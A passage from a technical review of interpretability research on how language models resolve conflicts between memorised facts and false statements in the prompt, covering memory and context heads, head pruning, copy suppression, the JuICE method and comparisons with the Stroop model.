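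Jin and colleagues infer three stages from these results, similar to those Geva and colleagues found for recall without a conflict. Early MLPs enrich each element of the prompt, attention passes the question's relation and country to the last position, and later heads extract the answer. The difference is that some of these later heads extract it from memory and others from the context. Jin and colleagues place the conflict in this third stage, where the outputs of the two kinds of head merge.

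In the Stroop network, the colour and word pathways stay separate until they reach the response units. The transformer's two routes share more of their processing. Both answers require information about the question to reach the last position first, and only the third stage divides into heads that favour one city or the other. The routes still meet late, as in the Stroop model, and newer language models show something similar. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that the two cities' scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network. However, the logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable as a word, and the processing that decides between the answers could begin earlier.

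Another of Jin and colleagues' experiments suggests that it sometimes does. They gave GPT-2 XL a true statement followed by a false one, as in "The capital of Poland is Warsaw. The capital of Poland is London." The model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. When the researchers blocked connections again, they found that the model was now copying this answer from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name.

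Simple addition does not explain this well. If the two copied cities cancelled each other out and recall decided the answer, blocking the country's name should still have weakened the true answer. Memory seems to have acted before the response, by influencing which city the heads copied. The Stroop network has no equivalent, because its word pathway cannot change what the colour pathway carries. Position may explain part of the preference, since the true statement came first in the template.

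### Pruning heads in bulk

Jin and colleagues then tested whether removing heads would settle the conflict. They called their method PH3, and it begins with path patching. To score a head's support for the contextual answer, they ran the model on the original prompt and recorded what every head produced. They ran it again with an unknown-word symbol in place of London. Finally, they returned to the original prompt and held every head at its original output except one, which received its output from the altered run. The score is

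context score = London's lead over Warsaw in the original run − London's lead with that one head swapped

averaged over many prompts. Freezing the other heads keeps backup heads from compensating. A similar score for memory measures Warsaw's lead, and its altered prompt hides both mentions of the country.

To increase contextual answers, the researchers set the heads with the most negative context scores to zero. To increase memorised answers, they did the same to the heads with the most negative memory scores. They usually set about 5% of all heads to zero, which is 60 in GPT-2 XL.

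| Average over eight models | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers, when pruning to favour memory | 49.7% | 93.7% | +44.0 percentage points |
| Contextual answers, when pruning to favour context | 50.3% | 88.8% | +38.5 percentage points |

The eight models ranged from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and came from five families. Pushing models towards the memorised answer worked very well, though it had barely worked when Yu and colleagues amplified single heads. This is probably because many heads copy from the context, so an experimenter has to remove a group of them before the model answers from memory.

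The results are stronger evidence for separate routes than Yu and colleagues' interventions on single heads, because PH3 removes heads without reversing them and the model still produces the other answer. But the scores do not quite separate heads that recall the memorised answer from heads that copy the contextual one. A head that reads only "Poland" and recalls Warsaw should behave similarly whether the prompt contains London or the unknown-word symbol, so its context score should be close to zero. A strongly negative context score suggests that a head reacts to London itself, for example by lowering London's logit, as a suppression head does. Pruning such heads would increase contextual answers without removing the model's route to Warsaw.

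Pruning the heads also had less effect on other kinds of question. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using questions about capitals, then tested the pruning on official languages, continents and the countries that cities belong to. Pruning helped to some extent on every group of questions, and they concluded that they had found universal memory and context heads. But when the question was which country a city is in, pruning to favour memory raised memorised answers only from 37.5% to 54.7% on average across the eight models, compared with a 44-point gain on capitals. In Pythia-6.9B, the rise was only half a point. A general copying route should have transferred more fully, because copying from the prompt should work the same way for any relation.

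Jin and colleagues caution that these heads may have other functions, and that removing them may damage the model's abilities in ways they did not measure.

### What pruning costs

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured some of that damage in *CUB*, a benchmark for techniques that make models rely more or less on their context. It includes prompts whose context contradicts a memorised fact, and others whose context is irrelevant to the question. When the context is irrelevant, a model scores if it keeps the answer it gave without any context.

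The table shows results for two models, in per cent. The first four rows use CounterFact, and the last two use Natural Questions, which pairs harder questions with passages from Wikipedia.

| Model and prompts | Measure | No pruning | Pruned to favour context | Pruned to favour memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, conflicting | Follows context | 56.5 | 89.7 | 4.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B, irrelevant | Keeps its own answer | 91.5 | 62.4 | 90.5 |
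| Qwen2.5 7B, conflicting | Follows context | 36.0 | 96.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, irrelevant | Keeps its own answer | 79.0 | 16.7 | 84.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B, conflicting passages | Follows context | 43.9 | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conflicting passages | Follows context | 65.6 | 63.6 | 59.5 |

Pruning to favour memory gives the clearest evidence for separate routes in these two models. It nearly eliminates contextual answers on CounterFact, yet the models recall facts about as well as before when the context is irrelevant. Removing one pathway in the Stroop network would likewise leave the other working. But the same pruning barely changed how often instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B followed a conflicting context, and it did not have the desired effect in GPT-2 XL.

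After pruning to favour context, Qwen2.5 7B kept its own answer in only 16.7% of the prompts with an irrelevant context, down from 79.0%. Deleting a memory pathway would cause this drop, because the model could no longer retrieve its memorised answer. Deleting the heads that hold back copying would also cause it, because the model might then copy from a context unrelated to the question. The benchmark's scores do not distinguish these explanations.

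Success on CounterFact is also weak evidence of transfer to other facts. About 80% of the CounterFact prompts in CUB concern capitals, so this version is much closer to the original task than the one on which Yu and colleagues' intervention failed. On the Wikipedia passages, where most questions are not about capitals, pruning changed the scores by only a few points.

A better prompt worked as well without changing any heads. With it, Pythia 6.9B followed 99.6% of the conflicting CounterFact contexts and Qwen2.5 7B followed 97.8%, and both models still usually kept their own answers when the context was irrelevant. Hagström and colleagues note that the default CounterFact prompt contained no instructions, and they ask whether some techniques help only when the prompt is poor.

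### Does practice set the strength?

When Yu and colleagues reversed head 15.7, the effect of frequency also mostly disappeared, and the model gave contextual answers at about the same rate for rare and common countries. Amplifying the context head left the frequency effect in place. This suggests that practice acts through the memory route, as in the Stroop model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 4% of answers were still memorised after the reversal, which left little room for any difference between countries.

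Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the frequency experiment, but not the interventions on heads, on 31 models ranging from GPT-2 to the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They did not have most of the training data, so they estimated a country's frequency from how common its name is in general text. By their criteria, 17 of the models supported the original finding. The table shows the share of memorised answers for the rarest and most common tenths of countries in some of these models.

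| Model | Rarest countries | Commonest countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | 10.8% | 67.1% |
| Pythia-12b | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral-3 Base 14B | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-Base 4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base 14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

The effect is very large in Pythia and absent in the biggest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that their frequency estimates may not match the text Qwen3 was trained on. Alternatively, they suggest, Qwen3 may have seen so much text (36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia) that it learned even rarely mentioned countries well enough for extra exposure to make no difference.

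The second explanation is compatible with the Stroop model, in which training also brings diminishing returns as the error shrinks. But a simpler explanation for Qwen3 14B is that it almost never gave the memorised answer to this prompt, so the rate of memorised answers could not differ much between groups of countries. The model had learned the capitals, since its memorised answers rose from 0% to 95% when the researchers replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The simpler explanation doesn't account for Qwen3-Base 14B, whose memorised answers stayed between about 21% and 32% at every level of frequency.

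Even where the frequency effect is strong, some of it may come from absent memories rather than weak ones. Yu and colleagues included every country, whether or not the model knew its capital. Models are less likely to have learned the capitals of rare countries, and a model that has never learned a capital will tend to repeat the one in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear case of absent memories with book authors. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models almost never gave the memorised author in a conflict, but they could not name the author without a conflict either.

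Model size is also a poor stand-in for practice. Every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had no more practice than the smaller ones. They still tended to give more memorised answers, although Pythia-2.8b gave more than Pythia-6.9b in these tests.

The contextual route fits the practice account less well, because its strength can change within a single prompt without any change to the weights, which are what practice alters in the Stroop network. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice, Pythia models of every size favoured it in 85% to 97% of cases. In Pythia-2.8b, inserting a passage of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of contextual answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered that share by up to 39 points in models from other families.

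*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tests memory strength differently, using more capable models. It uses Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model would know the answer to each of 450 factual questions. In one condition, the model saw a false statement and then the question. In another, it answered the question first, then saw the false statement with a note that a new source disagreed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

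| Model | False statement alone: obscure facts | False statement alone: famous facts | After answering first: obscure facts | After answering first: famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

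With the false statement alone, four of the five models followed the context at least 94% of the time, however famous the fact was. Only Llama 4 Maverick followed the context less often when the fact was well known. This appears to contradict Yu and colleagues, since the strength of a memory hardly affected the outcome.

Interference can reduce the leading answer's margin without changing which answer wins. Jeripity Venkata's experiment could not detect this because it recorded which answer each model gave but not the logit difference, so the result is weaker evidence against the Stroop model than it seems.

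When the models had answered first, fame made a clear difference in all of them except Gemini. Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that the strength of a memory matters when something has activated it. But the model's first answer is now part of the prompt, so the model can copy it, as GPT-2 XL copied Warsaw when the prompt contained both cities. Many of the first answers were also wrong (GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and DeepSeek V3 about 40%), and the main analysis did not separate them from the right ones. An obscure fact may therefore have been easy to override because the model never knew it.

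CUB measured memory strength more directly, as the probability a model gives to its top answer when it sees only the question. On CounterFact, the stronger the memory, the less the model tended to follow a conflicting context (a correlation of −0.44). On the Wikipedia passages, there was almost no relation (0.09). Memory strength thus seems to matter most when the context is a single bare sentence, which is also the setting where Yu and colleagues found their effect.

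Instructions affected answers more than fame did in Jeripity Venkata's study. When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models almost always gave the false answer. When it said to use their own knowledge, with the same false statement still in the prompt, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer in 6% to 12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. The older models that Jin and colleagues tested could not follow such instructions reliably. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory and ignore the context reduced its memorised answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

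When the newer models had to rely on their own knowledge, they still did better on famous facts than on obscure ones. DeepSeek gave the false answer for 76.5% of obscure facts and 39.4% of famous ones. This resembles the Stroop pattern, in which the instruction determines the task and the strength of each pathway affects how well a person performs it.

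## Heads that favour the memorised answer by suppressing the contextual one

The world-capitals studies scored heads by the difference between the two answers' logits, which does not show whether a memory head raises the memorised answer's logit or lowers the contextual answer's. Ortu and colleagues examined the two logits separately and found that, in GPT-2 small, the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer did so by lowering the contextual answer's logit.

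Ortu and colleagues looked at the logits of the memorised and contextual answers separately. In GPT-2 small, the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer did so by lowering the contextual answer's logit.

### The "Redefine" prompts

The researchers built their prompts from CounterFact. A typical one is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where Google is the contextual answer and Apple the memorised one. They used 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, all with single-token answers. GPT-2 gave the contextual answer in 96% of cases. Pythia gave the memorised answer more often than GPT-2, in about 30% of cases.

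The original study was meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement. When Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiments for *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), they found that this filter had not worked. The true answer was the top prediction for 9,137 of Pythia's prompts but only 5,179 of GPT-2's, so GPT-2's memory of the fact was weak or missing in nearly half of its prompts. The main result still held under a stricter filter, with GPT-2 giving the contextual answer 95% of the time on 6,098 prompts that passed.

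Ortu and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the last position. Both answers' logits rise from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and Google's is clearly higher after the fifth layer. The difference between the two logits hides most of how much the losing answer, Apple, gains, because equal increases cancel out.

Attention contributes more to Google's lead than the MLPs do. In the replication, the attention part of a layer added at most about 1.3 to the logit difference, in layers 7 and 9, while an MLP added at most about 0.7. Two heads supply 75% of layer 7's contribution to Google's lead, and another two supply 65% of layer 9's. All four are ordinary context heads, which attend to "Google" and raise its logit.

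### Two heads that lower the false answer

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10) push strongly against the contextual answer. The model has 12 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 11 is the last. L10H7 accounts for 33% of the attention heads' total contribution against the contextual answer, and L11H10 accounts for 37%.

These heads attend mainly to "Google", as the context heads do, but they lower Google's logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the network. They also raise Apple's logit less than the average head in their layers does. Heads that recalled the fact should attend to "iPhone" and raise Apple's logit.

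The distinction between suppressing the contextual answer and boosting the memorised one matters when a third word is possible. In this invented example, a head shifts the logit difference between Google and Apple by 4.

| Situation | Google | Apple | "the" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head acts | 15 | 13 | 12 | Google |
| The head raises Apple by 4 | 15 | 17 | 12 | Apple |
| The head lowers Google by 4 | 11 | 13 | 12 | Apple |
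| The head lowers Google by 4, but the model remembers Apple only weakly | 11 | 11.5 | 12 | "the" |

Lowering Google's score lets the word with the next-highest score win. That word is Apple only if another component has already supported it enough. In the last row, a head that instead raised Apple's score by 4 would still have produced the right answer, because Apple would have reached 15.5.

When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads in GPT-2, memorised answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the heads' attention from the last position to "Google" by five raised memorised answers to about 50%, although it changed only two of 33,264 attention weights. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised memorised answers from 30% to about 50%.

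Multiplying attention weights is an artificial intervention. A head's weights normally add up to 1, but a multiplier of 5 would raise a weight of 0.5 on "Google" to 2.5, which the head could never reach by itself. The multiplier also has to be moderate. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted 5,032 memorised answers in 10,000 prompts with a multiplier of 5 and 5,274 with 10, but only 70 with 100, because the model began to produce other words. The effect also depends on which heads are boosted. When they boosted random heads in the same layers by up to ten times, GPT-2 mostly kept giving the contextual answer.

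Yu and colleagues had much less success when they amplified their single memory head on the capitals prompts. Ortu and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because their prompts covered more topics, which let them identify fewer, more specialised heads, and because their change was more narrowly targeted.

### Copy suppression

L10H7 was already known from a different line of work. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out to explain what this one head does on ordinary web text, where there is usually no conflict between the prompt and a fact. They describe its main job in three steps:

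1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head lowers the word's logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

Much of McDougall and colleagues' evidence comes from the head's weights and requires no prompts. They calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model was about to predict a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head would attend most to an earlier copy of that token. The second calculation is an idealisation, and they found that it doesn't fully capture how the head behaves on real text.

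To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. The restricted head could lower only the logits of tokens that it attended to, and only when those tokens were among the 5% in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model:

share explained = 1 − (distance from the intact output with the restricted head) / (distance with the head's direct effect averaged out)

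The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By this measure, suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, leaving almost a quarter unexplained. The researchers do not say exactly when suppression switches on or how strong it will be. Another head, L11H10, also suppresses copying.

Many words become more likely to recur once they have appeared, but early layers may copy them too much, and suppression would correct this. McDougall and colleagues offered this as one possible reason why such heads form, and suggested checking whether the heads appear in training at about the same time as copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since traced suppression through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, using the sentences in which John hands a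 drink to someone and the missing word is "Mary". Early in training, the models temporarily give "John", the name that appears twice, a higher probability than "Mary", because some heads already copy it.

The head that later suppresses the repeated name hardly responds during this phase. In the smallest model, it gives the second "John" less than 1% of its attention when performance is worst, and 85% a thousand training steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin gave the early models this one head's fully trained weights, the preference for the right name rose by between 35% and 68% of the amount it would gain by the end of training. Copying therefore comes first in these models, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct it. Dahiya and Blondin caution that they have not shown why copying comes first.

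### Why no fact is needed

Copy suppression predicts Ortu and colleagues' result even if no head retrieves the fact that Apple made the iPhone. On the "Redefine" prompt, context heads in layers 7 and 9 copy "Google" to the last position. L10H7 then attends to "Google" because the residual stream already favours it, and lowers its logit. In the next layer, L11H10 reduces any remaining lead in the same way. None of these steps depends on Apple, so the two heads should lower Google's logit just as much if the prompt is about an invented product that was not in the model's training data.

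One of McDougall and colleagues' tests comes close to the case of a head suppressing the contextual answer in favour of a memorised one. They gave models repeated sequences of random tokens. In the repeat, an induction head raises the score of the token that followed the current one the first time. L10H7 lowered that token's score more than any other head in GPT-2 small. Random sequences contain no facts to recall, so a memorised answer cannot have caused the suppression.

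This also explains why ablating the two heads widens Google's lead and makes Apple lose most of the few prompts on which it had narrowly won. Campregher and colleagues found the same 65 memorised answers in 10,000 when they zeroed only the heads' attention to the false answer, so the loss does not depend on any information the heads take from "iPhone".

The same mechanism complicates experiments on the context heads. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy "Google", the later heads suppress it less, so "Google" regains part of its lost support. McDougall and colleagues measured this recovery, called self-repair, on the drink sentences. When they ablated the main copying heads, the two suppression heads accounted for 39% of it.

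### What happens when the prompt is true

Ortu and colleagues described the heads as suppressing the counterfactual answer, which leaves open whether the heads suppress it because it is false or because it is copied from the prompt. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads should make the model less likely to say "Apple" if they suppress copying in general, but should have little effect if they suppress only answers that conflict with the model's memorised facts.

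When the prompt stated the true answer, strengthening these heads made the models less likely to give it. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the heads' attention was multiplied by five, and less than 70% of the time when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and mostly produced "the" or "also" instead. Heads that help the memorised answer in a conflict thus work against the same answer when the prompt states it.

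With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 switched from the false answer to the true one in more than half of the conflict prompts, but it kept most of its answers to the true prompts. We would expect this difference if recall and copying both support Apple when the prompt is true, since the heads would then have more to counteract.

Some tasks require a model to suppress a correct answer. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the MLPs raise the logits of all three answers, including any the model has already given. From about layer 28, attention heads attend to the answers already in the list and lower their logits, and the MLPs strengthen the effect. For example, if a model has already listed Beijing as a Chinese city, the heads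 lower Beijing's logit because it is in the text, even though the model remembers it as a correct answer. This keeps the model from repeating Beijing when it has to name another city.

### How much of the memorised answer comes from memory

Suppressing the contextual answer cannot by itself produce the memorised one, such as "Apple", so something else must supply it when boosting the heads raises the share of memorised answers to 50%. In GPT-2, the prompt often supplies it. Many CounterFact questions ask which company makes a product, and the product's name includes the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007".

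Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name contained the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. About five in six of its true answers therefore came from prompts that already contained them. Once the heads had suppressed the false company, GPT-2 may have copied "Honda" from "Honda Aviator", in which case its answer still came from the context. In the prompts without such a hint, 45% of its answers were neither the true one nor the false one, as in the last row of the invented example.

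Dotsinski and colleagues found the same problem when they sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic. Two topics, cars and computers, made up more than half the set, and nearly all their questions were about manufacturers. Boosting the two heads made true answers outnumber false ones only in those two topics and in "Internet and Telecom".

They also rewrote the prompts as questions, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", and kept the 4,329 for which GPT-2 gave either the contextual or the memorised answer. They then boosted the heads.

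| GPT-2 small's answer to the question prompts | Heads unchanged | Attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| Contextual | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The boost nearly eliminated contextual answers, but replies that were neither contextual nor memorised increased more than twice as much as memorised answers did. The paper reports that memorised answers made up 94% of the total after the boost, but that total excludes the 1,403 replies that were neither. The share is 64% when they are included.

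Pythia-6.9B shows more real recall. Only 29% of its prompts contain a hint, and on the others, boosting the three heads raised the share of memorised answers from about 30% to about 40%. So for some facts, the model had recalled the right answer but gave it only when the contextual answer was suppressed more strongly.

Ortu and colleagues used a separate model of word similarity to sort the prompts by how similar the two answers were in meaning. The more similar they were, the more often the memorised answer won, and Pythia gave it in almost 45% of the most similar cases. This is hard to explain by suppression alone, because a head that lowers whatever word the model is copying has no obvious reason to work better when the true answer is a similar word. The memorised answer may compete more strongly in those cases, but the similar pairs may also come from topics with more hints, which this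 comparison did not check.

### Other wordings and other models

The 96% rate of contextual answers depends heavily on the second sentence repeating the first. Switching to the question format raised GPT-2's share of memorised answers from 5% to 50% without any change to its heads. Dotsinski and colleagues attribute this to copying, which is easier when the model only has to finish a sentence it has already read.

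Campregher and colleagues also reworded the false statement as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." When the final sentence kept its usual form, GPT-2 gave 2,186 memorised answers in 10,000, compared with 412 for the original prompts. When both sentences used the "Consider" form, it gave 45. The contextual answer is therefore strongest when the two sentences match, as expected if induction heads supply much of its support.

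The first word of the prompt matters less. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with five alternatives, the share of true, memorised answers stayed between 1.9% for "Review" and 6.4% for "Assess". "Fact Check" produced fewer of them than "Redefine" (3.4% against 5.0%), so GPT-2 evidently did not follow these words as instructions about which source to use.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads were much less specialised. One head clearly favoured the contextual answer, while support for the memorised answer was spread over many. Removing the context head or boosting the two strongest memory heads raised memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that the mechanism may be less concentrated in this model, or that the logit lens fails to find the heads that matter. The lens showed almost no activity in the first 15 layers, then a sudden jump in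 the last layer.

Results from a smaller relative of that model make the second explanation worth taking seriously. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads where a slight change in output would most affect the logit difference. This method also finds heads that act through later components. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the top five context heads cut the share of contextual answers by 31 percentage points, while disabling random late heads had almost no effect. Disabling memory heads had a weaker effect in this model too. Across the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, disabling five memory heads raised the share of contextual answers by 4 to 25 points.

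The suppression account is less complete outside GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found only weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. Campregher and colleagues found that L20H18, one of the three Pythia-6.9B heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted, has a strong effect when the answer is a place or a language but very little when it is an organisation. They also found that its weights promote words about places and languages. A head that suppressed all copying should not be so selective. L20H18 may suppress copying only within certain subjects, or it may combine suppression with some knowledge of those subjects.

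### A different kind of inhibition

The Stroop model also has inhibition, but it comes from evidence for the competing answer. When the network names the red ink of the word GREEN, the red ink inhibits "green". Without any ink colour, nothing that the word GREEN activates would inhibit "green".

In GPT-2, the word that the heads suppress also triggers the suppression. The equivalent in the Stroop network would be an extra unit that the word GREEN activated and that then inhibited the response "green". This unit would make colour naming easier without carrying any information about colour. An experimenter who removed it would see colour naming get worse, and might wrongly conclude that it was part of the colour pathway. Calling L10H7 a memory head could lead to the same mistake. The name is based on the head's effect on the logit difference, but the head produces that effect by counteracting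 the context heads.

The later version of the Stroop theory, in which rival responses inhibit one another directly, also lacks this mechanism. "Red" would have to be active before it could inhibit "green", whereas the heads can suppress "Google" without any support for "Apple".

The task demand units are a closer comparison because, like L10H7, they can weaken the influence of any word. However, they act on a pathway before it reaches the responses, and the instruction determines their setting. L10H7 lowers the copied answer's logit after the copying, and lowers it more when the model predicts that answer more strongly. It therefore fails the test for control set out earlier.

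Jin and colleagues may also have pruned heads like L10H7 to make the model favour the context. This possibility weakens their experiment as evidence for a separate memory route.

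## Heads that serve both answers

The suppression heads in GPT-2 small have much the same effect from prompt to prompt, but other heads are less consistent. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found heads that favoured the memorised answer on one kind of prompt and the contextual answer on another. In the Stroop network, a unit in the word pathway always carries the word, so heads like these are evidence against a match between transformers and the Stroop model.

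### One fact, three prompts

Li and colleagues asked for each fact in three ways. The table shows the prompts for the capital of France, and how often Gemma-2b gave the real capital across all the countries they tested.

| Condition | Prompt | Real capital given |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | An unfinished sentence that asks for the capital | 94.1% |
| Substitution | One sentence that gives Beijing as the capital, then the same sentence unfinished | 15.1% |
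| Coherent passage | A paragraph that gives Beijing as the capital and describes it as the heart of France, then a question and an unfinished answer | 1.1% |

Fouilhé and colleagues found that similar coherent passages of about 120 tokens made the contextual answer more likely in all 31 of their models, although the increase in probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.57.

Li and colleagues then tested Gemma-2b on the capitals it knew while zeroing the attention part, the MLP or both in one of its 26 layers. They measured how this changed the memorised answer's probability. Without a conflict, removing almost any part lowered it. After a substitution, removing some parts lowered it and removing others raised it. After a coherent passage, removing almost any part raised it. Removal raised the probability in all three conditions for only six attention parts and one MLP, and for no whole layer.

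Some of this pattern would probably appear whatever the parts did. When there is no conflict, the memorised answer starts out very likely, so most kinds of damage will lower its probability. After a coherent passage, its probability starts at about 0.03 and can hardly fall. The count is also strict because it requires a rise. Removing a part that only copies from the context should change nothing when there is no conflict, since the part has nothing to copy. Each attention part also contains several heads, which may favour different answers.

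### Heads whose effect reverses

The single-head results are harder to explain away. Li and colleagues looked for the heads whose removal most increased the probability of the contextual answer after a substitution. The table shows how removing each of the top four changed the probabilities of the contextual and memorised answers.

| Head removed | Substitution: contextual answer | Substitution: memorised answer | Coherent passage: contextual answer | Coherent passage: memorised answer |
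|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The paper calls these "context heads" because removing them promotes the contextual answer. By the definition used so far, they are memory heads on the substitution prompts, because their presence helps the memorised answer. Two of the four, heads 9.3 and 13.5, do the opposite after a coherent passage, supporting the contextual answer and working against the memorised one.

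Li and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. They call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, where "parametric" means stored in the weights. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the passage causes the reversal. The coherent prompt is longer than the substitution prompt, repeats the false capital and adds a question. Any of these differences might matter, given how much phrasing and filler text changed the answers in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests.

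A head can also change its role where no fact is in dispute. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. One of them, L11.H4, works against the right answer on two rule-following tasks but supports it on an antonym task.

### When removals stop adding up

If memory heads and context heads worked independently, removing several context heads should raise the memorised answer's probability more than removing one. Li and colleagues tested this with coherent passages, using a small share of the prompts to find the heads whose individual removal most increased this probability. They then removed different numbers of these heads on the remaining prompts. The probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but only to 0.14 with ten.

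They suggest that removing some heads changes what later heads do, but the same drop could occur even if every head's output stayed fixed. In this invented example, removing any one of ten heads lowers London's logit by 2 and Warsaw's by 0.5. The last logit stands for all other words combined.

| Heads removed | London | Warsaw | Other words | Probability of Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | 10 | 5% |
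| One | 13 | 11.5 | 10 | 18% |
| Three | 9 | 10.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Ten | −5 | 7 | 10 | 5% |

Each head supports both cities but supports London more. Removing a few heads helps Warsaw because London loses more support, while removing all ten takes away so much of Warsaw's support that other words score higher. Heads like these would serve both answers without changing their role. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know whether the later heads' outputs change.

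### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues propose a way to find out, called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). It first selects heads using only four examples, each with all three kinds of prompt. A head qualifies only if scaling its output up, or scaling it down, helps the desired answer in every condition. JuICE keeps the five best heads of each kind in small models and ten of each in larger ones.

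The model then reads the prompt twice. The first run is normal, and JuICE saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, it changes each of these heads as follows:

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

A positive β strengthens the head's output from the first run, and a negative β subtracts it. The researchers chose the values of β using separate validation data.

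Suppose an early head helps a later head find London in the prompt. If the early head is removed, the later head can't find London and recalls Warsaw instead. Removing both heads in a single run also removes this support for Warsaw. JuICE subtracts the support for London that the later head gave in a first run, when both heads were intact, and leaves its support for Warsaw in place.

If every head's output stayed the same, the one-run and two-run methods would give identical results for any β, because the saved output would equal the current one. When Li and colleagues combined several heads as in the removal experiment, the one-run method was unstable but the two-run method kept working. This difference is better evidence of interaction between heads than the drop from 0.24 to 0.14, because fixed outputs cannot explain it.

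The next table gives the percentage of memorised answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. PH3 is the pruning method of Jin and colleagues, which here uses 200 examples to choose heads.

| Model and method | No conflict | Substitution | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2b, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2b, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
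| Gemma-2b, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, unchanged | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, one run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

JuICE worked less well in some of the other four models. In Phi-2, it restored the memorised answer after a coherent passage only about half the time, though PH3 never did. JuICE can also make a model favour the context. On five tests of this, it raised Gemma-2b's average score from 45.0% to 66.2%. In one test, the model is told to end a quote with "early" and given the opening "Better late than", so it has to avoid the familiar ending.

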